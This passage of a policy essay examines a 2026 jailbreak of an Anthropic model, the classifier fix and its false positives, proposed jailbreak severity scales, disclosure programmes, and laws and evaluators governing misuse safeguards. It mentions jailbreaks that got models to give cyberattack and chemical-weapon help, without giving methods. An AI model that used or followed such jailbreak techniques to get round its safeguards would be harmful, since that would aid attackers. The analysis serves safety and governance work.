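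On the technical question, Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger case. The officials' public arguments were about who had reported the jailbreak and how powerful Mythos is, not about what the jailbreak had produced. A potentially important exception was Semafor's report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But according to Nolan, it was unclear what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

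The commentator Zvi concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when asked. This view has some merit, because a developer can misjudge a report about its own product, and a pause of a few days would have been less disruptive than the 18 days of controls. But a company that doesn't know what the threat is can't do much to check it in 90 minutes.

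### What the fix cost harmless users

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also sends routine coding and debugging requests to Claude Opus 4.8 more often. Anthropic says that when the classifier doesn't block the technique, the response may still contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objects that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Moussouris adds that most of the organisations with the greatest need for AI's help will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to put up with the interruptions. Even reading about jailbreaks can trigger a block. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that its writer was switched to Opus 4.8 while using Fable 5 to look for research on them.

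Anthropic reported how often the new classifier stops the technique, but not how many more harmless requests it flags, which could easily matter more. If programmers send a hypothetical 10 million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags one more in every 1,000, then 10,000 more requests a day go to a weaker model. Those users would get worse service so that the classifier can block something that, by Anthropic's own account, attackers could already do with a small model like Claude Haiku 4.5. The patch got Fable 5 back online, but by that account it did little for security.

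### A scale for severity

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a common way to rate jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
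| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

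The assessor adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an attack example that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

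The assessor can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow technique has exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, because the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another one. The rule stops a developer from downgrading an embarrassing result after scoring it, but doesn't prevent them from setting the scores too low in the first place.

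A rating also needs a date, because the capability gained from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 gets a serious rating, but the same behaviour today is rated CJS-0. A developer's unfixed jailbreaks can therefore become less severe just because rival models have improved.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

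Amazon's finding would score at least moderately on three of the axes. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth is above zero. It needed only plain requests, although people had to do some of the work by hand. Newspapers described it within days, so it would now get the maximum score for discoverability.

If the capability gain is zero, as Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implies, none of this matters and the finding would be CJS-0. If the government was right that the technique gave access to dangerous Mythos abilities, the capability gain could be as high as 4 and the finding would be near the top of the scale. The whole dispute is therefore about the capability gain score, which the scale can't settle without a better test.

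Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were either already known or planted by the researchers. The comparison shows that those answers would have been little use to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique could have made Fable 5 reveal in other code. A more informative test would apply the technique to code containing flaws that weaker models have tried and failed to find. If Fable 5 found them, the capability gain would be high. If its classifiers intervened, as Anthropic designed them to do for hard-to-find flaws, a score of zero would be well supported. Zero is probably right, but a result from this test would have been much more convincing to a sceptical official.

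Moussouris argued that the behaviour can't meaningfully be fixed because it is part of what makes the model useful. She meant that there was nothing to fix, but her argument could be read as a reason to rate the jailbreak higher. Under the draft scale, a jailbreak is a candidate for a higher level if it exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch.

### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

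The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published its own scheme while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also has four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests that the jailbreak works on.
- Depth is whether it works for a single message, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is.
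- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Help that attackers can get elsewhere counts as low on the third axis, so Amazon's finding would raise the same question as on Anthropic's scale. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to answer it by reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants, and testing it on models from across the industry. Anthropic would then not be the only one running the comparison that clears its own model.

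0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many vendors and models a technique affects, and the rest on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. If one technique gets the same help from five companies' models, 0DIN's score goes up because more products need fixing. Anthropic's score may go down, because an attacker who has four alternatives gains less from the fifth. Both scores are useful, but comparing them directly would be misleading.

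The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader system, which also covers problems such as tampering with training data. Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of that project, argues that it would be a better home for a common standard, since a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will struggle for credibility. Resilient Cyber also warns against repeating a mistake made with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. For years US federal agencies used its scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer was for. A jailbreak scale could have the same problem, because a technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can control a company's servers.

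### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a software bug

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by changing the faulty lines, then confirm the fix by rerunning a test that previously failed. A safety classifier has no faulty lines to change because it learns a boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples. CNAS explains that a boundary learned this way never generalises perfectly. To patch the classifier, the developer adds examples of the new jailbreak and retrains it, which also moves the boundary for similar requests.

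This causes several problems that a software patch mostly avoids. Harmless requests close to the boundary may be wrongly flagged, as happened with Fable 5. If each patch wrongly flagged another one in 1,000 harmless requests, 50 patches could together flag 5% of them. Developers can correct some of these errors by retraining on better examples, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. A patch may also stop the reported wording but miss a variation on it. The 99% figure for Fable 5 applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. A stronger retest would also have red-teamers who know how the old technique worked try to revive it on the patched system.

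Attackers can also look for another jailbreak. In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how long it will take to find the next successful attack, and how useful a patch is depends on that time.

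One advantage of hosted models over ordinary software is that the developer can put a new classifier in front of every user at once, without waiting for customers to install an update.

Google has said that dealing with jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is right that nobody can fix every jailbreak, but a developer can still fix a particular one quickly, and needs a report to do so.

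### How much a report is worth

The time before a developer hears about a jailbreak can matter more than the time it takes to write a patch. Suppose that attackers find n serious jailbreaks a year, that each stays unknown to the developer for d days and then takes w days to fix, and that these periods don't overlap. The share of the year in which attackers have a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{n\,(d+w)}{365}$$

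As a hypothetical example, if a developer takes 20 days to hear about each of six jailbreaks in a year and another 10 days to fix it, attackers have a working jailbreak for 180 days, about half the year. Fixing each jailbreak twice as fast would reduce this to 150 days. Hearing about each one after five days instead of 20 would reduce it to 90.

Developers rely partly on bounties to learn about jailbreaks. Some bounties look for weaknesses before release. For example, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers that it hadn't yet deployed publicly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). But people keep finding jailbreaks after release, often outside any bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It was one of the models that FAR.AI's leaderboard attacks had failed to break.

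### Nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks that concern CBRN weapons. Researchers must first get into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades their findings against criteria the researchers can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It isn't clear that a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

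Researchers whom the programme rejects, or who won't sign its agreement, have no safe way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Posting it online would give it to attackers before anyone could fix it. Testing for harmful answers also breaks the developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be taking a legal risk.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Gemini users can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't describe the method behind it or find out whether anyone acted on the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

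Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. An understaffed team could equally explain a single unanswered email. But developers have a clear incentive to underrate the reports they receive, since they like to announce that their models have survived outside testing.

Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 are an exception. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about CBRN because the government pressured it over cyber, not because the risks differ.

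When a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, someone can patch the software, but nobody can take back a published weapon protocol. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it.

### Disclosure through a third party

Security researchers settled a similar argument about software long ago. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw gives the company a few months to fix it before publishing. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports, passed them to every affected company and arranged when to make them public, so no single company can keep a finding secret.

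Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would vet researchers, grade their reports on a common scale, notify all affected developers at once and pay bounties from a fund that the developers share. In the meantime, they ask developers to publish their grading criteria, keep their programmes open all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

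The disclosure process used for software flaws needs some changes before it will work for jailbreaks. Software users who have installed a patch are safe when the details of the flaw are published. But a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the embargo has to last until the slowest company has a fix, and downloaded copies of open-weight models will never get one. The clearing house may therefore never be able to publish the method for the most dangerous jailbreaks. It could still publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix. Anyone could then put real values for n and w into the formula above, which outsiders can't do while non-disclosure agreements cover the findings.

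In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers are free to ignore the reports it sends them.

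## What laws, governments and outside assessors can require

A developer that ignores a jailbreak report usually risks only embarrassment. A rule could change that, but only if it states what the developer has to achieve, lets someone check whether it has, and penalizes failure. The table shows how far the main existing instruments meet these conditions.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Who checks | What follows from failure |
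|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety policies | Whatever the company has promised | Mostly the company | Criticism, unless a law makes the promise binding |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State officials | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess severe risks, reduce them and report on both | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
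| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, though it can offer early access | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Nothing under the order |

### Policies that companies write for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for holding back a release.

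Most of the policies define capability thresholds, which specify in some detail whom the safeguards have to stop and from doing what. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns novices who want to make a known threat. Microsoft distinguishes between helping someone with a science degree and helping someone with a doctorate. The policies are much vaguer about how well the safeguards have to work once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's policy aimed for "acceptable levels" of risk, a phrase that doesn't specify an amount of effort or a probability that anyone could test.

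The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when rivals release better models. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so its threshold gets harder to reach each time another company releases a model with the same ability. Although OpenAI's baseline is fixed, its framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

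All twelve policies provide for updates, which companies need because attacks and models change quickly. But this means a promise is guaranteed only until the next version, and a company that finds a safeguard too expensive can rewrite the promise instead of keeping it.

Eleven of the policies commit the company to protecting its model weights from theft, which is irrelevant when the company releases those weights publicly. METR's list includes Meta, which has released open-weight models, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The developers of some of the most capable open models had therefore not made even these loose promises.

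### California's law makes the promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer qualifies if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but the developer chooses where to set them.

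A company can therefore break the law by promising strong safeguards and failing to deliver them, but not by promising weak ones, which gives companies an incentive to write vaguely. xAI's policy, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", wording that would be hard to violate. Companies can also amend their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

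The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach as a way to collect evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the technical expertise. It also gives public bodies the power to verify those disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

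The same report recommends that California make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. As passed, SB 53 requires a report when a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm. This leaves a gap for misuse, because a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone generally doesn't qualify, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

SB 53 treats letting people copy and modify a model as a form of deployment, so it covers open weights, but it doesn't require the safeguards to survive modification. The law disregards the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't another AI model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers.

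### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk, including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached" by the model. They must base these tiers on what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. A developer could therefore include a limit on expected harm like the threshold T in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model.

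This is the closest any of the four instruments comes to requiring a guarantee. Its main weakness is that each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, enough to affect a decision about release. These powers are only four months old, so developers have little experience of how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "robust enough".

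The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. That would work well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would stop only the official downloads, and people could keep using the copies they already had.

### A voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on developers' cooperation. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. Trump had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the final order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

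The order puts the NSA in charge of classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The NSA's director decides which models the reviews may include, but the order gives no specifics on safety testing (Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026)). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new reviews to build on that work.

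Classified tests have an advantage, because a developer can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But the public can't see the results either, so a company could say that its model went through a government review, and nobody outside would know whether the model had done badly.

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration used export controls to shut down Fable 5. So the government has the power to stop a release, but it has no published standard from which developers could learn in advance what their safeguards must withstand.

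In September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It too is voluntary, although Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times (2026), *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

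An advance review would be most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. But a Chinese developer has little reason to let the NSA examine its model early. Without early access, government testers can download the model only once it is available to everyone.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers normally see a finished product or a special version the developer prepared for them. Since October 2026, a few have had much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

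This kind of access allows checks that red-teaming can't replace. Someone attacking the public product would not have found that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers weren't running on its human feedback platforms, but an assessor who could read deployment records might have. An assessor could also check how long bans delay attackers, or whether the company left out an inconvenient test.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require redactions. The first assessment under the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not misuse. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The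 company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than silent editing because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for the reasoning. If Anthropic redacted a misuse assessment as heavily, the public might learn that METR found the safeguards adequate without learning how many hours of attack the safeguards had withstood.

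OpenAI also has assessors working inside the company, though NPR reported that their access appears much more restricted than Sam Altman had promised. Limits on access can matter as much as redactions. If a company restricts assessors to an agreed subject, for example, they may not be able to investigate a problem they find just outside it.

Outside assessors need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she has a stake in this, but she's right about repeatability. If a second team can't rerun a test on the next model, nobody will know whether the safeguards have become weaker.

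### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes that delay mainly to the security of the weights and to alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values.

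The pause is the clearest case so far of a developer delaying a launch because of weak misuse safeguards. It also shows what a voluntary measure can leave out, because the announcement gives no test that the classifiers have to pass. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far short the classifiers fell, or whether they have improved enough when the pause ends. If Anthropic lowered its standard in January, outsiders couldn't distinguish that from an improvement in the classifiers.

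Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay. This is weak evidence against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price, since it covers only one morning's trading.

### Amodei's proposed legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The two that would matter most for misuse are mandatory testing of models by government agencies, or organisations they license, and the government's power to block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its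 latest AI model over safety concerns*). The speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, mainly addresses loss of control.

Having licensed testers, rather than the developer, decide whether safeguards are good enough would fill the biggest gap in SB 53. How much this achieved would depend on the standard they applied. If the law required only "adequate" safeguards, the testers would face the same vagueness as OpenAI's advisers do today.

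David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it should control, often by keeping out competitors. Mandatory audits could keep out small companies, which would find them harder to afford than Anthropic would. A revenue threshold like California's would mostly solve this problem, but it would also exempt small developers with dangerous models.

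The charge applies more strongly to a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to Congress earlier. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

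The word "imminent" would make the standard very hard to meet in misuse cases. An evaluator can show that a safeguard breaks after seven hours of work, but can rarely show that a particular attacker is about to break it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, the Fable 5 suspension would have fallen far short of this standard, so the company had an obvious interest in proposing the standard. Having labs pay their evaluators is also a problem, even with the condition attached. A lab that dislikes a strict evaluator could hire a more lenient one the next year, unless the government assigns evaluators.

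Amodei's November essay is less favourable to the industry than the October draft, which would have overridden some state laws. Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

Other critics don't want to leave the matter to AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That's a good reason not to let Anthropic write the tests, but a weaker reason to reject tests written by a government. Congress may soon take up the question. Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic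 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The weakest provider

Even a perfect law for one company would buy limited safety, because attackers can choose another company's model. Suppose that a task requires ability k, that model i has ability cᵢ, and that breaking its safeguards takes effort Eᵢ. An attacker who knows the options needs only

$$E(k)=\min_{i:\,c_i\ge k}E_i$$

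Public safety depends on the least protected model that can do the job. Suppose four models can all help with an attack, and their safeguards take 200, 100, 20 and 5 hours to break. The attacker needs only five hours. Doubling the first model's 200 hours to 400 doesn't change that, but raising the last model's five hours to 20 quadruples the attacker's work. For a harder task that only the first two models can do, the attacker needs 100 hours, which is why strong safeguards matter most on the most capable models. If an open-weight model gains the same ability, the time needed drops to almost nothing.

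Companies have poor incentives to strengthen their safeguards. Most of the benefit goes to the public, while the developer pays for the classifiers and loses users who are tired of refusals. Competitors with lax safeguards avoid that expense and may pick up those users. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all calling for strict limits on the same day. Each company can accept the burdens of regulation more easily if its rivals have to bear them too, which helps explain why leaders of competing labs would ask for it together.

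Amodei's answer has been a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for practices that candidates care about, but it had not worked well enough for safeguards by the summer of 2026, when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race to build powerful AI, which is not worth it if the leader's own standards are still too low.

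### Raising the minimum

A common minimum standard addresses the problem directly. In the example above, a 20-hour requirement would create work for only one company and make the attacker take four times as long. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a modest version, covering only fixed attacks that some developers already stop. A legal version would have to change regularly, because developers would train against a known test and attackers would move on to methods it didn't cover. It would also need a separate rule limiting what open-weight models can do after fine-tuning.

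Liability makes a developer pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, so nobody has to specify the right safeguard in advance. Published comparisons would help a court decide what is reasonable, since it is hard to call a safeguard too much to expect when two competitors already have it. But the incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. Suppose an attack causes $100 billion of damage, the developer can pay at most $10 billion, and a court has an even chance of tracing the attacker's help to the developer's model. The developer then expects to pay $5 billion, a twentieth of the harm. Tracing would be especially hard for an open-weight model.

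Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. They're right about mass-casualty weapons. Governments could rely much more on liability for smaller cyberattacks, where a company could pay the full damages and stored conversations may show what its model did.

National standards and courts can do little about models from abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that Amodei relies too heavily on a slowdown within the United States, and that getting the risks very low probably requires international coordination. Lifland's main concern is superintelligent AI that escapes human control, but the argument applies at least as strongly to misuse, because an attacker in any country can download a Chinese open-weight model, whatever rules American developers must follow.

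An international agreement could cover such models. Governments could negotiate it at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose governments matter most for frontier models.

Governments might find a narrow agreement easier to reach than one on broad principles, and more useful, because broad principles wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. They could agree, for example, that every developer must let an outside body fine-tune each new open-weight model and test it for biological weapons abilities before release. China and the United States would both be exposed to a pandemic that started with either country's model, so both have reason to want that test. The White House has already taken a small step in this direction, according to Amodei's essay, by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The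 hotline could help each country learn sooner of a danger found in the other.
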